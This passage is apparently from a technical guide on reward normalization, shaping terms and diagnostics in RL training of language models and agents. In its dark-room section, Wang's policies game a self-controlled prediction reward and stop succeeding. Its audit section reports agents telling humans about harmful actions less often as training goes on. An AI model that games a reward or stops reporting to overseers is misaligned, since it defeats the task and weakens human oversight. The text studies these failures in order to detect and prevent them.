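GDPO also doesn't recover every difference that a sum hides. With equal weights, it gives zero advantage to three rollouts that score (1, 1, 0) on one term and (0, 0, 1) on the other, although Liu and colleagues give this as an example where it would produce nonzero advantages. The second term is always 1 minus the first, so its normalized values are the negatives of the first term's, and the two cancel.

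The paper also counts how many distinct advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces the most. That count is weak evidence of a better training signal, since adding random noise to each reward would also make almost all advantages distinct.

### When every rollout fails

Suppose that four rollouts all fail at the task and differ only in a small shaping reward: 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Their mean is 0.015 and their standard deviation is about 0.0112, so GRPO gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Multiplying or dividing every reward by ten scales the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same.

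The same shaping reward has almost no effect on the advantages once one rollout succeeds. If the first rollout had earned 10 for the task, the standard deviation would be about 4.32, and the three failures would have advantages between −0.580 and −0.575. The shaping term therefore has almost 400 times as much effect in the group where every rollout failed.

The next table shows the difference in advantage between the best and worst of the four failures under three methods. With a weight of 0.1, the raw shaping scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give the rewards above.

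| Weight on shaping | Total normalized (GRPO) | Mean subtracted, no division | Each term normalized, then weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.68 | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 2.68 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 2.68 | 0.3 | 2.68 |

Lowering the weight has no effect in the GRPO column. It does have an effect in the last column, but the size of the raw differences doesn't matter there, so shaping scores of 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 would give the same results.

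A team can therefore think of a group where only one term varies as a small run that uses that term as the entire reward. The group pushes the policy at full strength toward whatever behavior the term produces on its own.

### The dark room

Wang's preprint describes what happened when many groups were like this. Wang is an independent researcher, so the results come from one person's runs. The title refers to the *dark room problem*, the puzzle of why an agent that tries to minimize surprise wouldn't retreat to a dark room where nothing unexpected happens.

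The earlier placebo comparison used predictions as an extra training target. Here they were a reward term instead. At each step of the ALFWorld household game, the model predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The reward for the step was

$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the latest score and λ was usually 0.1. These rewards telescope, so they can change a rollout's total by at most 0.1, against 10 for completing the task.

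This term looks like potential-based shaping, but its potential is the accuracy of the policy's own predictions, so it depends on the policy. That breaks one of the conditions of the shaping guarantee. The limit of 0.1 still holds, and would make the term minor in most algorithms.

In a group where every rollout fails, the total for rollout i is $C + \lambda s_i - p_i$. C is the shared task reward, $s_i$ is the accumulated change in prediction score, and $p_i$ is the accumulated penalty for invalid actions. If the prediction term supplies nearly all of the variation, then

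$$A_i \approx \frac{\lambda (s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda\, \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

and λ drops out. This holds only while the spread of $\lambda s_i$ is much larger than the spread of the penalties, and much larger than the constant of 0.000001 that the software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the penalties dominate instead, λ drops out for a different reason, because the prediction term hardly matters. The size of λ makes a difference only when the two spreads are comparable.

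The formula uses whole rollouts for simplicity, but Wang's software pooled every step from the four rollouts in a group, up to 200 steps, and normalized each step's own reward. The telescoping limit doesn't constrain these individual rewards, because prediction scores can rise and fall throughout an episode even if the changes sum to almost nothing. Pooling also allows more extreme advantages, since one value out of four can be at most 1.5 sample standard deviations from the mean, while one out of 200 can be about 14 away. In the failed groups, Wang measured positive and negative advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9.

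### What the collapsed policies did

| Model | Early peak in success | Decline began | First test at 0% | Success without the prediction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | none | steps 15–20 | step 30 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4% at step 25 | about step 45 | step 85 | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6% at step 20 | about step 48 | step 65 | 45.0% |

All three policies ended up predicting perfectly but never succeeding, and their episodes ran to the 50-step limit. Wang replayed the collapsed 1.7B policy for 12 episodes alongside a healthy one. The collapsed policy visited 1.25 locations per episode instead of 4.6, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time instead of 21%. It also made far fewer invalid actions (0.5% against 17.3%), so a team that tracked only prediction accuracy and invalid actions would have thought it was the better policy.

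Wang explains this as a feedback loop. When success is rare, many groups fail completely, and the policy learns from those groups to be predictable. It then stays in familiar places and succeeds less often, which produces more groups that fail completely. The share of such groups rose to 100% and stayed there in two runs that logged it.

All eleven runs that kept this reward and divided by the standard deviation within the group collapsed, not counting runs in a synthetic environment where the policy almost never succeeded to begin with. Larger groups of 8 and 16 rollouts didn't prevent the collapse. It also happened on a different task, the simulated store WebShop, where success fell to 1.0% with the prediction reward, compared with 60.4% without it. WebShop's task score varies continuously, so rollouts seldom tie exactly, but Wang suggests that the scores in a group were still close enough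 together for the prediction term to dominate.

The coefficient sweep tested the algebra. With λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and success ended at 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0%, so a tenfold cut in the coefficient did not improve success. The sweep can't show which term dominated the failed groups, because penalties would also produce a result that doesn't depend on λ, and Wang logged only batch averages for the two terms. The baseline runs provide better evidence that the prediction term was responsible, since they had the same penalties and normalization and never collapsed.

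### What prevented the collapse

Each figure below comes from one 4B training run, tested on 140 games, so differences of less than about 10 points mean little.

| Training setup | Success |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no prediction reward | 42.9% |
| Standard GRPO with the prediction reward | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 57.9% |
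| Prediction reward, completely failed groups dropped | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward, terms normalized separately | 27.9% |

Removing the division was enough to restore baseline performance. The prediction term's contribution to the advantages fell to about 0.1, close to its raw size. But the term didn't improve performance, since the same setup did at least as well without it. Dropping the failed groups also prevented the collapse, which supports the explanation of where the pressure came from, but it discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step.

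Fading λ to zero before success began to fall prevented the collapse. A slower fade didn't help, because success was already falling when λ had only reached 0.068. After a collapse, nothing Wang tried brought the policy back. One attempt removed the division 70 steps after the first test with zero success, but by then there were no successes left to learn from, and the next 11 tests were also at zero.

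Another run replaced the prediction scores with random numbers that varied as much from step to step. Success averaged 23.4% in the small tests during training, compared with 49.5% for the baseline, but the policy never got stuck at zero. Amplified noise was enough to slow learning badly. A full collapse seems to require a term that the policy can control, though that may not be sufficient, because two other controllable rewards did not cause a collapse.

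### A warning before success reaches zero

Wang turned the pattern into an early-warning rule, which raises an alarm once all of these have happened:

- The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, has declined.
- Prediction accuracy has reached 0.95.
- Average episode length has reached 95% of the limit.

Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and applied the rule to 14 others. The rule flagged all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, and raised one false alarm in the other 11 runs. Entropy alone would have done much worse, because it also fell to very low levels in healthy runs, including the one Wang trained with the prediction reward but without the division.

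Three collapses is a small sample, and two of the 11 healthy runs had influenced the design of the rule. Wang never scored the runs that finished later, several of which collapsed. The rule also depends on a prediction term and a step limit, so most teams couldn't use it without changing it.

A more general monitor is each term's share of the variance within a group:

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\text{Cov}(w_k r_k,\; R)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

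The shares add up to 1. In the group of four failures, shaping has a share of 1, and in the group with one success its share is close to 0. Training code that computes the terms separately can log these shares with almost no overhead. A team can also calculate them before training, using groups of rollouts sampled from the starting policy. If a shaping term has a share near 1 in most groups, lowering its weight a little won't help.

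### GDPO on tool calling

After GDPO normalizes each term within its group and adds the weighted results, it subtracts the mean over the whole training batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. This second step keeps the advantages from growing with the number of terms. When Liu and colleagues left it out, training occasionally failed to converge.

Two small Qwen2.5 models were trained to call software tools for 100 steps on 4,000 example questions, with four answers per question. One reward term gave 1 point for using the required format. The other scored the model's calls from −3 to 3 by comparing them with the correct ones. The table shows averages over five runs on a public benchmark of function calls.

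| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures for both models, but the gains are modest, and the table doesn't show how much the five runs differed.

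The tool-calling comparison used equal written weights for correctness and format throughout, but the format term's effective weight differed between GRPO and GDPO. Suppose the correctness scores in a group have a standard deviation of 1.5, and one answer in four has the right format, so the format scores have a standard deviation of 0.43. Format would count about 29% as much as correctness under GRPO and equally under GDPO. Some of GDPO's better results could come from this change in balance. A GRPO run with a larger weight on format would test this.

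Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on coding problems with three reward terms, for passing tests, staying within a length limit and running without errors. The two methods passed almost the same share of tests on all four benchmarks, but GDPO produced fewer over-long answers and fewer programs with errors on each. On the Taco benchmark, for instance, 10.6% of GDPO's answers were over-long, compared with 14.7% for the other method. In the math experiments, GDPO generally did better on both accuracy and length.

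### Equal weights that were not equal

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurement of effective weights. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on math problems without correct answers. One reward term was the share of the model's seven sampled answers that agreed with the answer being scored, plus a small bonus for format. The other was the model's confidence in the words it produced. Each term had a weight of 0.5.

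Two training runs differed only in how the reward was normalized. One normalized each term separately, and the other normalized the sum. When the sum was normalized, the confidence term pushed on the probabilities of the model's words 10 to 20 times as strongly as the agreement term did. With separate normalization, the two terms pushed with similar strength.

| Accuracy on grade-school math (GSM8K) | Best | At step 280 |
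|---|---|---|
| Terms normalized separately | 73.0% | 67.2% |
| Sum normalized | 69.4% | 46.5% |

The gradient measurements show the imbalance was real, and a 20-point gap late in training is large. But each result comes from a single run, and Joarder and colleagues didn't try other weights. Confidence scores have a wider range than agreement, which lies between 0 and 1, so cutting the weight on confidence by a factor of about 15 might have closed most of the gap. However, a fixed weight wouldn't account for changes in the spread of the scores during training.

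Separate normalization alone didn't make these two terms safe either. The runs above also had a penalty on the small share of words that were making the model's choices less varied. With separate normalization but without that penalty, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

### Evidence against separate normalization

Wang applied a version of separate normalization to the prediction reward and capped that term's contribution at 0.1. This prevented the collapse, but the final success rates for the two seeds were 27.9% and 32.1%, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for the matching baselines.

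Wang attributes this to separate normalization, which keeps scaling the prediction term to the same size even when the raw differences have become trivial. Without the division, the term's influence shrinks along with the differences. The size of the term's contribution doesn't explain the result, since it was about 0.07, less than the 0.1 that did no harm when Wang removed the division. The example with four failures fits Wang's explanation, but no run tested it directly.

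Verma also reached a negative verdict on separate normalization, in a book chapter titled "GDPO: The Per-Channel Idea That Failed." An appendix contains logs from the runs, labeled G1 to G4. This is one practitioner's judgment, but it is a reason not to treat separate normalization as a safe default.

### Why removing the division helped once and failed once

Removing the division by the standard deviation rescued Wang's agent and left Liu and colleagues' model with no correctly formatted answers at all.

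| | Wang | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Household game, up to 50 steps | Tool calls in answer to a question |
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| Main term | 10 for success, otherwise 0 | −3 to 3 for correct calls |
| Smaller term | Change in prediction score, times 0.1 | 1 for correct format |
| What GRPO normalized together | Up to 200 steps from four rollouts | Four answers |
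| Result with division | 0.7% success | 76.3% correct format, 30.2% accuracy |
| Result without division | 52.9% success | 0% correct format, 29.3% accuracy |
| Runs per result | 1 | 5 |

The headline figures measure different things, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Wang's figure is success on the main task, while the 0% is a score on the smaller term. In both studies, removing the division seems to have weakened the smaller term. Wang's agent no longer perfected its predictions, and their accuracy stayed between 0.49 and 0.64. The tool-calling model no longer learned the format, though its accuracy on the calls fell by less than a point. Weakening the term helped in the household game, where predictable behavior was not a goal in itself, but did harm in tool calling, where the format was part of the goal.

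The tool-calling model's starting point may also have mattered. Before training, it got the format right in 4.7% of its benchmark answers. At that rate, about 18% of groups of four contain at least one well-formatted answer. If the correctness scores in such a group are nearly equal, the division enlarges the format difference and pushes the model strongly toward the right format. Without the division, that push would be small compared with the push from groups where correctness varies by several points. If so, the same amplification that ruined Wang's runs let the tool-calling model learn its format.

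Liu and colleagues instead describe the failure as a sign of training instability. Because the two studies differ in so many ways, neither account is settled. Repeating the tool-calling run without the division, but with a format weight of 3 or 6, would help test them. If the model then learned the format, the original weight was probably too small.

### Learners with a value network

PPO's value network predicts the return from each state, and the advantage is roughly the observed return minus that prediction. For a fixed policy, the total return is the weighted sum of the returns from each reward term, so an accurate prediction of the total is the same weighted sum of the predictions for each term. Each term's part of the advantage is therefore proportional to its written weight, and cutting the weight tenfold cuts that part tenfold.

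Wang trained one agent with PPO on the same prediction reward. It didn't collapse, and it succeeded 37.5% of the time in the small tests during training, though there was no PPO run without the prediction reward for comparison. RLOO, which subtracts a group average but doesn't divide, and REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, also avoided the collapse. GiGPO, which adds finer groups and keeps the division within them, collapsed. These are single runs, but together they suggest that the division within small groups causes the collapse, rather than normalization in general.

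Many PPO implementations also normalize advantages over the batch. This divides every rollout's advantage by the same number, which preserves the balance between terms. But if every rollout in the batch fails, a small shaping term can again supply all of the variation. This is much less likely in a large batch than in a small group. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, all the attempts fail 81% of the time in a group of four and about 19% of the time in a batch of 32.

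Multiplying the summed reward by a constant also keeps the balance between its terms, but it changes the sum's size relative to a fixed KL penalty.

Clipping the sum is riskier because it can remove the effect of one term in only some rollouts. Suppose a robot earns 10 for success at the end of an episode and loses up to 2 for energy use, and the code clips the sum to between −1 and 1. Every success then receives 1 regardless of energy use, but energy use can still change the reward for a failure.

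| Rollout | Task | Energy | Sum | Clipped sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, efficient | 10 | −0.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Success, wasteful | 10 | −2 | 8 | 1 |
| Failure, efficient | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Failure, wasteful | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

The energy penalty now affects the reward only when the robot fails. A robot that nearly always succeeds has almost no incentive to save energy, whatever weight the designers gave the penalty. Dividing the sum by 10 instead would have kept every value within the limits and preserved the differences between all four rollouts.

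## Finding which term drives a policy's behavior

A team can learn more about which term a policy is responding to by logging every term separately and, with some learning algorithms, by training a model to predict each term's future reward. The written weights don't show which term that is, because normalization and clipping can change how much each term counts.

### What to log

For each term, the training code should record:

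- its average total per rollout
- its standard deviation within a group of comparable rollouts, such as answers to the same prompt
- the share of rollouts in which it pays anything
- its correlation with every other term and with the task objective
- its share of the variance in the advantage

Suppose the log for a delivery robot looks like this partway through training.

| Term | Average total | Spread within a group | Rollouts that earn it | Share of advantage |
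|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying upright | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Speed | 12 | 3 | 100% | 90% |
| Smooth movement | 5 | 1 | 95% | 10% |
| Parcel delivered | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The upright bonus has the largest average total, but it has no effect on the advantages because every rollout earns the same 100 points from it. Speed accounts for 90% of the advantages' variance, assuming that speed and smoothness are uncorrelated. The delivery bonus also contributes no variance, but only because no rollout has earned it yet. The robot probably needs easier deliveries or partial credit before it can learn from that bonus.

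With no successful deliveries, the correlation between speed and success is undefined, so the team needs a finer measure of the task, such as distance covered toward the address. If speed had a correlation of −0.3 with that distance, faster rollouts would tend to make less progress, yet the term with the most effect on training would favor them.

Some reward code returns only the total. *TalkToAgent* (2025) includes a prompt that has a language model rewrite such code to return a separate value for each component, along with a list of the components' names. Before relying on the rewritten code, a team should check that the components add up to the original reward on recorded rollouts.

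### Why a 100-point term can change nothing

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a fork and predicts how much each term will pay if it goes left or right. (The delivery bonus is still zero either way.)

| Term | Left | Right | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying upright | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Speed | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Smooth movement | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Total | 106 | 107 | +1 |

With all the reward terms included, the robot goes right. Without the 100-point upright term, the totals are 6 for left and 7 for right, so it still goes right. Without the 2-point smoothness term, the totals are 106 for left and 105 for right, so it goes left instead.

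That is true only at this fork. If the left path were icy, the robot would expect to lose some upright points by taking it, and the upright term could determine the choice. A team therefore has to check many states before concluding that a term does nothing.

### One predicted return per term

The numbers in the table are *Q-values*. A Q-value is the return that a policy can expect if it takes a certain action now and then carries on as usual. Returns add up term by term for a fixed policy, so Q-values do too:

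$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

Most algorithms that learn Q-values learn only the total. In *value decomposition*, the network learns a separate $Q_i$ for each reward term, and the algorithm adds them up to choose actions.

The weights are outside the $Q_i$, so a team can calculate how a different weight would change a single choice without any training. At the fork, the robot would choose left once the weight on speed exceeds 2. This assumes that the robot's behavior after the fork stays the same, but retraining on the new weights may change it.

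MacGlashan and colleagues showed in 2022 how to add value decomposition to *actor-critic* algorithms, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts returns. Their main example, SAC-D, adapts the soft actor-critic algorithm (SAC). Its critic has one output per reward term and learns each output from that term's reward. SAC also gives a bonus for varied actions, which SAC-D treats as one more reward term.

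This simple version did clearly worse than SAC, and two changes fixed it. The first changed how the predictions of SAC's two critics are combined. SAC takes the lower prediction, because a policy trained to maximize predictions tends to find ones that are too high. Suppose critic A predicts 10 for progress and −4 for falling, while critic B predicts 7 and 0. Their totals are 6 and 7. Taking the lower prediction for each term gives 7 and −4, a total of 3, which is lower than either critic's total. SAC-D instead uses all the predictions of the critic with the lower total, here 10 and −4.

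The second change is CAGrad, a method from multi-task learning. It adjusts each update to help the term that would otherwise improve least, which keeps one term's large prediction errors from dominating the update.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared the algorithms on eight simulated control tasks, with ten runs each. With both changes, SAC-D did slightly better than SAC overall, although its scores varied more. It did much better on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, in which a two-legged robot crosses obstacles. Without CAGrad, it did badly on Ant, in which a four-legged robot rarely fails. The critic therefore had few examples of episodes ending early, and its predictions for them had large errors. On a version of Ant that never ended early, SAC-D came much closer to SAC.

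The drawback is slower training. On the obstacle course, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26. A team that only wants a diagnosis could avoid this slowdown by freezing the policy and fitting separate predictions to its recorded rollouts.

### Measuring influence

For a choice between two actions, a tester can delete a term and see whether the choice changes. A robot's motors have a continuous range of settings, so MacGlashan and colleagues measure how far deleting a term would shift the next small adjustment to the action:

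$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \big\rVert$$

Here $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without term i, λ is the size of the adjustment, and $\nabla_a$ is the slope with respect to the action. The difference between the two totals is just $w_i Q_i$, so the formula simplifies to

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\,|w_i|\,\big\lVert \nabla_a Q_i(s,a) \big\rVert$$

A term's influence is how steeply its weighted prediction changes around the chosen action. A constant term has no influence, however large it is, because its slope is zero. Dividing each term's influence by the sum of all the terms' influences gives its *fractional influence*.

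If the chosen action is the best one and isn't at the limit of its range, the weighted slopes in this formula add up to zero. With two terms, the weighted slopes must then be equal and opposite, so each term has a fractional influence of 50% whatever its weight. With more terms, none can exceed 50%. The measure is therefore more useful early in training or when there are several terms to compare.

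MacGlashan and colleagues plotted fractional influence over one attempt at the obstacle course. The reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling, except when the robot was about to fall into a pit and once it could no longer get past an obstacle. In the second case, it stood still instead of risking a fall.

The researchers also tracked each reward term's influence throughout training on Lunar Lander. The landing reward had almost no influence at first, while the crash penalty's influence started high and then declined. The shaping terms for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence to the end, which the researchers took as a possible sign that the policy relied too much on shaping.

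A correctly implemented potential-based term shifts the return of every action in a state equally, so it has no influence once the predictions are accurate. If a term that is supposed to be potential-based shows substantial influence, either the code implements it incorrectly or the predictions are inaccurate.

### Faults that the predictions exposed

MacGlashan and colleagues describe three problems that they found by looking at the terms separately.

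On Lunar Lander, the predictions for the landing reward stayed flat near the end of successful episodes while the actual return kept rising. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the critic couldn't predict how soon the reward would come. The researchers left the reward unchanged and added an observation that counts the time since the lander stopped moving, then trained new predictions on 2,000 recorded rollouts. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, the correlation between predicted and actual returns rose from 0.52 to 0.996.

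The second problem was that the predicted return for the crash penalty drifted above zero once the agent had learned to land, even though the penalty can never be positive. The researchers capped the training targets at zero and penalized positive predictions. This made the predictions easier to interpret but didn't improve the policy.

The third problem came from the reward. On the obstacle course, an untrained robot is far more likely to fall than to walk, so it learns about the falling penalty first. Early in training, that penalty had much more influence than the reward for moving forward. The robot did not move forward, and its predicted return for doing so was close to zero. The researchers suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration, so they started its weight near zero and raised it to 1 during training. Over ten runs, this clearly increased forward progress in the first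 200,000 updates compared with a constant weight.

This last comparison is the most convincing diagnosis of the reward among the three, because a controlled experiment tested the cause that the influence scores suggested. The published formula for the schedule brings the weight to 0.999 after only 10,000 updates, but the text describes a rise over about one million, so a team copying the schedule should check the units.

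### Explaining a single choice

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of predictions to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Its *reward difference explanation* lists each term's prediction for the first action minus its prediction for the second, as in the last column of the fork table.

When there are many terms, a *minimal sufficient explanation* picks out the most important ones. Suppose a lander prefers firing its main engine to doing nothing, with these differences between the two actions: velocity +6, distance to the pad +4, leg contact +1, fuel −5 and angle −3. The disadvantages total 8. The smallest set of advantages that outweighs them is velocity and distance, which total 10, so the explanation leaves out leg contact. It also lists the disadvantages that make both advantages necessary.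 Velocity alone outweighs either fuel or angle, but not the two together, so the explanation includes both fuel and angle.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the shaping terms almost entirely determined the agent's choices in Lunar Lander. Even near the pad, where they expected crash avoidance to matter most, velocity and distance determined the action. The 2022 influence scores from MacGlashan and colleagues are consistent with this finding, although both teams studied the same game.

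These explanations are only as good as the component predictions, and an earlier method called HRA produced misleading predictions. It trained each component as if the agent would act only to maximize that component's reward. In a small grid world, the HRA agent reached the cell below a treasure and then walked into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. The gold component predicted that the agent could still collect gold if it waited, and the treasure component predicted that it could still collect the treasure, but no single policy could act as both predictions assumed.

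Juozapaitis and colleagues instead pick the next action using the total, then update every component for that same action:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s', a')$$

The arrow stands for a small step toward the value on the right, and this version includes the weights in the rewards. They proved that each component converges to its correct value under the best overall policy when the algorithm stores values in a table and tries every action often enough. Neural networks have no such guarantee. They also saw HRA on Lunar Lander predict large positive values for terms that could only subtract points. They traced these predictions to small optimizer errors that grew as the network trained on its own predictions.

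### Do the explanations help people find faults?

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people with no AI training watch an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing the predicted reward for each term, some saw maps of what the agent's network was sensitive to, some saw both, and some saw neither. People who saw the bars described the agent's decision-making more accurately on average. But when the groups were compared individually, only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither.

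The agent also wrongly predicted large penalties for attacking its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned these values while taking random exploratory actions, which sometimes did hit its own side, and kept them after exploration stopped. Only eight participants pointed out this fault. All eight had seen the bars, which is encouraging, but about half of the participants saw the bars, so most of those who could have noticed the fault did not. More information also did not reliably help people predict the agent's next move. At three of the 14 decisions, the group that saw both explanations did worst and the group that saw neither did best.

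Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could identify an agent's priorities, which is closer to what a reward designer wants to know. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they report that reward decomposition helped more than summaries of the agent's behavior at decisive moments, though the summaries gave additional help when two agents' preferences differed only slightly.

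How people review the evidence may matter as much as what they see. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues studied a structured procedure based on the military's after-action reviews. Participants who used such a review found far more bugs, and did so more consistently, according to AIhub's *pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022). This supports using a review procedure, but it doesn't test reward bars by themselves.

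More recent work mostly extends these methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several systems that combine reward decomposition with other explanations. Even experienced practitioners still seem to need such tools. When Muslimani and colleagues had practitioners choose between reward functions without any other information, 55% did no better than chance at picking the ones that would improve the policy.

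### When the learner has no Q-function

GRPO doesn't train a critic, so a language model trained with it has no predicted return for the actions it didn't take. The team can still split each answer's advantage into one part per reward term.

Suppose an answer earns 1 point for being correct and 1 point for being short. In a group of four, one answer is short but wrong, one is long and right, and two are long and wrong. The totals are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The short wrong answer has an advantage of 1, with +1.5 from length and −0.5 from correctness, so the length term is making a wrong answer more likely. Listing the answers whose parts have opposite signs is a quick way to find examples to read.

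Joarder and colleagues measured gradients and found that one reward term pushed 10 to 20 times as strongly as another. GRPO's main training loss is a sum over tokens of each token's advantage times the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This sum splits into one part per reward term. The researchers calculated how each part would change the log-probabilities of the tokens in the model's answers, then compared the overall sizes of those changes. This requires no backpropagation through the network, so it adds little computation.

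For each token, the result is roughly the probability ratio times that term's part of the advantage, so a team that already logs those parts has most of the same information. The probe also accounts for answer length, because a long answer contributes more tokens. Joarder and colleagues left the written weights out of the measured sizes, which didn't matter for them because both weights were 0.5. A team with unequal weights has to multiply them back in. The probe excludes the KL penalties, since they don't belong to any one reward term.

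Joarder and colleagues argue that a gap between two reward terms in the log-probabilities should carry over approximately to the network's parameters, because both terms act through the same network, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose two tokens' log-probabilities depend on the parameters in exactly the same way. The first term pushes both log-probabilities up, while the second pushes one up and the other down by the same amount. Both terms have the same size under the probe, but the second term's pushes cancel and leave the parameters unchanged. A 10-fold gap is therefore probably meaningful, but a twofold gap may not be.

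Training a policy on each reward term alone can help identify which term causes a fault, because it shows how each term fails by itself. Joarder and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each reward separately and on both together, without their extra penalty for loss of variety.

| Reward | What happened to the answers | When grade-school math accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | Became longer and more varied | From 71.8% to 0% between steps 120 and 140 |
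| Confidence only | Shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100 by step 60 | Fell steadily to 0% by step 200 |
| Both | Became short and repetitive | From 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260 |

The combined run failed in the same way as the confidence-only run, which suggests that the confidence term caused the failure. To test this, the team could restart the combined run from step 200, once unchanged and once without the confidence term. If the short, repetitive answers appear only in the unchanged run, the confidence term is responsible, though the run without it might later fail in the same way as the agreement-only run.

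### From a suspicion to a test

Logs and influence scores help identify likely causes, but only a controlled run can confirm them. Suppose the delivery robot earns 2 points for each second it stays upright and loses 1 for each second the delivery takes. At an ordinary fork, the upright term has no influence because it adds the same reward on both paths. But if the team deletes that term and retrains, each second now lowers the robot's score by a point, so it may learn to fall over at once to end the episode.

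The controlled run that takes the least compute usually starts from a checkpoint saved before the fault appeared. The team continues training from it several times with the suspected term and several times without it, keeping everything else the same. The team can separate some causes in the table faster using saved data, but should still confirm any fix with a training run.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
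|---|---|---|
| One term rises while task performance falls | The policy exploits that term, or training is unstable for another reason | Continue from an earlier checkpoint with and without the term |
| A term has a large total but almost no influence | It pays the same for every action, or the critic predicts it badly | Try different actions from the same states and compare the term's actual returns |
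| Predicted and actual returns differ for one term | The observations lack something, or the critic has seen too few examples | Fit new predictions to the same rollouts with the missing information added |
| A penalty has a positive predicted return | The code has the wrong sign, or the critic has made an error | Run the term on known cases |
| The policy does nothing | A penalty blocks early learning, or the full reward favors doing nothing | Continue training a skilled policy on the full reward |
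| Changing a term's weight has no effect under GRPO | Normalization cancels the change, or the term hardly varies | Check its share of the variance in saved groups, which is near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second |
| Removing a term has no effect | The term does nothing, or another term does the same job | Remove both terms |
| Two terms have large advantages but the policy barely changes | The terms cancel out, or the KL penalty is too strong | Train without one term, then separately with a smaller KL penalty |

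## Auditing the trained policy before relying on it

An audit looks for faults that nobody has noticed yet by examining what the finished policy does, whereas tracing can start only once a fault is known. The audit requires rollouts and careful judging but no new training.

### Measures that training never touched

The audit starts with task measures that the team neither rewarded nor used for tuning. Choosing a checkpoint by its test score counts as tuning, so the audit needs a different test. Verma chose checkpoints of the search agent using tests of about 36 questions. Two of the best scores, 66.7% and 41.7%, fell to 55.6% and 35.0% on tests with 500 samples.

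A behavior that isn't rewarded can get worse during training while other measures hold steady or improve. In 2026, the company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work as an organization, in which a lead agent hires up to eight specialists and all of them learn from one shared reward. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) reports tests of the model in three scenarios where the agents should refuse a harmful action and tell a human about it. The agents refused almost every time throughout training, but in two of the three scenarios they reported to humans less often as training went on. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed this decline. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because the reward didn't include it, though their experiments don't isolate the cause.

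### Counting kinds of failure

A success rate does not distinguish between types of failure. In the drawer experiments in *CriticHack*, for example, success and wrong-object failures rose together. The team therefore needs to list the failure types before it sees the results, then count how often each occurs.

Verma's method is one practitioner's practice, but it is easy to copy. The training code writes one line per rollout, containing:

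- the question, the full response and the final answer
- the score from each reward term
- the searches and the documents they returned
- whether the retrieved text supports the answer
- whether the agent changed its query after a failed search
- flags for cut-off or unreadable responses
- the type of failure, if any

Verma logs every evaluation rollout, but only a sample of the training rollouts if there are too many to log. Grouping the failures by benchmark led to a different repair for each benchmark.

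| Benchmark | Most common failure | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | Imprecise answer taken from the text | Stricter extraction of the answer |
| PopQA | Search missed an obscure subject | A better or fresher search system |
| MuSiQue | Chain of searches too short | More turns, or easier questions first |
| 2Wiki | Multi-step searching decayed late in training | Stop earlier, or control entropy |

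Verma believes that such a log would have shown the collapse of the ungated reward before step 1,302. The claim is plausible, but it was made in hindsight and no run tested it.

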